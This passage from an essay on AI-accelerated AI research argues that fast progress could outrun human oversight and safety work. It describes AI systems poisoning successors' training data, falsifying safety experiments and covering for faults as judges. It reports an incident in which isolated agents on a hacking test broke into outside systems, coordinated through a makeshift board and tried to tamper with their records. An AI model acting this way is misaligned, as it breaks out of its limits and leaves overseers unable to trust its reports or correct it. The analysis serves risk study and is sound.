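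Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* calls it very unlikely that AI research will go from twice its normal speed to 100 times within a few years, as one forecast has it. One reason it gives is that language models showed no sign of becoming far better than people in a narrow field, as AlphaGo did at Go. Since the proofs of 2026, that reason no longer holds in mathematics, but the proofs have not shortened the time it takes to train a model, which the forecast also included.

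Erdil is still a skeptic, but in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published in November 2026, he gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. These estimates are consistent if he thinks AI research may either take off soon or run into obstacles that last for many years. A 20 percent chance within about two years is a good reason to prepare, even for someone whose median date is 2040.

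### Why speed would weaken oversight

Premise 4 is that people couldn't oversee progress this fast. Developers learn much of what they know about a model's faults from months of use, and they use it to correct the next model. Ord points out that larger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that most safety practices need more than two years to put in place. By contrast, in the example with r = 1.5, progress reaches ten times today's pace after a year and a half.

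Speed also helps some threats more than the defenses against them. AI might design a virus and a vaccine equally fast, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person. Chan's group expects a smaller imbalance in computer security, where attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI.

People would meanwhile become less able to judge the work. Researchers who no longer run experiments get less practice at spotting bad ones, and a faster process leaves less time to read the results. They would then need help from AI systems, including in checking the next generation of AI systems.

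AI systems that help build and test their successors can pass faults on to them. Clymer and colleagues describe how an AI system with goals its developers didn't intend could put harmful material into a successor's training data, falsify a safety experiment, or fail to report bad behavior when developers use it as a judge. Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation has a 5 percent chance of acquiring a serious fault that the checks miss. The chance that at least one of ten generations has such a fault is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If the fault makes a system approve the same fault in its successor, all later generations may have it too. Ten generations at today's pace would carry the same risk, but they would take years, so people would have far more time to discover the fault.

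A company could use several AI systems as independent checks on one another, but this works only if they stay independent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Roughly 1,200 agents were supposed to be working in isolation, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The incident is only indirect evidence about AI overseers, since these agents weren't checking other systems, but it shows that developers can't take isolation for granted.

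### Whether safety research can keep up

If AI speeds up all research on AI, it should speed up safety research too. Chan's group accepts that it could, and there was some evidence for this in April 2026, when Claude agents outperformed two human researchers on a safety problem. But it took people to discover that the agents' result didn't fully transfer.

Human review limits how much AI can speed up safety research. Suppose a safety study takes two weeks of experiments and four weeks of human review. If AI makes the experiments ten times as fast, the study takes 4.2 weeks instead of 6. But if AI progress has also become ten times as fast, AI advances as much in those 4.2 weeks as it used to in 42, so safety research falls far behind despite having sped up. It could keep pace if AI also took over the review, but Clymer and colleagues advise against relying on AI systems to assess safety evidence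 without a compelling reason to trust them.

People could instead delay AI development until safety work catches up. Both Ord and Chan's group discuss limits on how much AI systems may improve in a given period, and a developer that finished its safety work before starting on the next model wouldn't need to do that work quickly. Such a rule would matter most when AI was improving fastest, but it would also be hardest to keep then. At ten times today's pace, a company that paused for a month while its rivals continued would fall behind by what is now ten months of progress.
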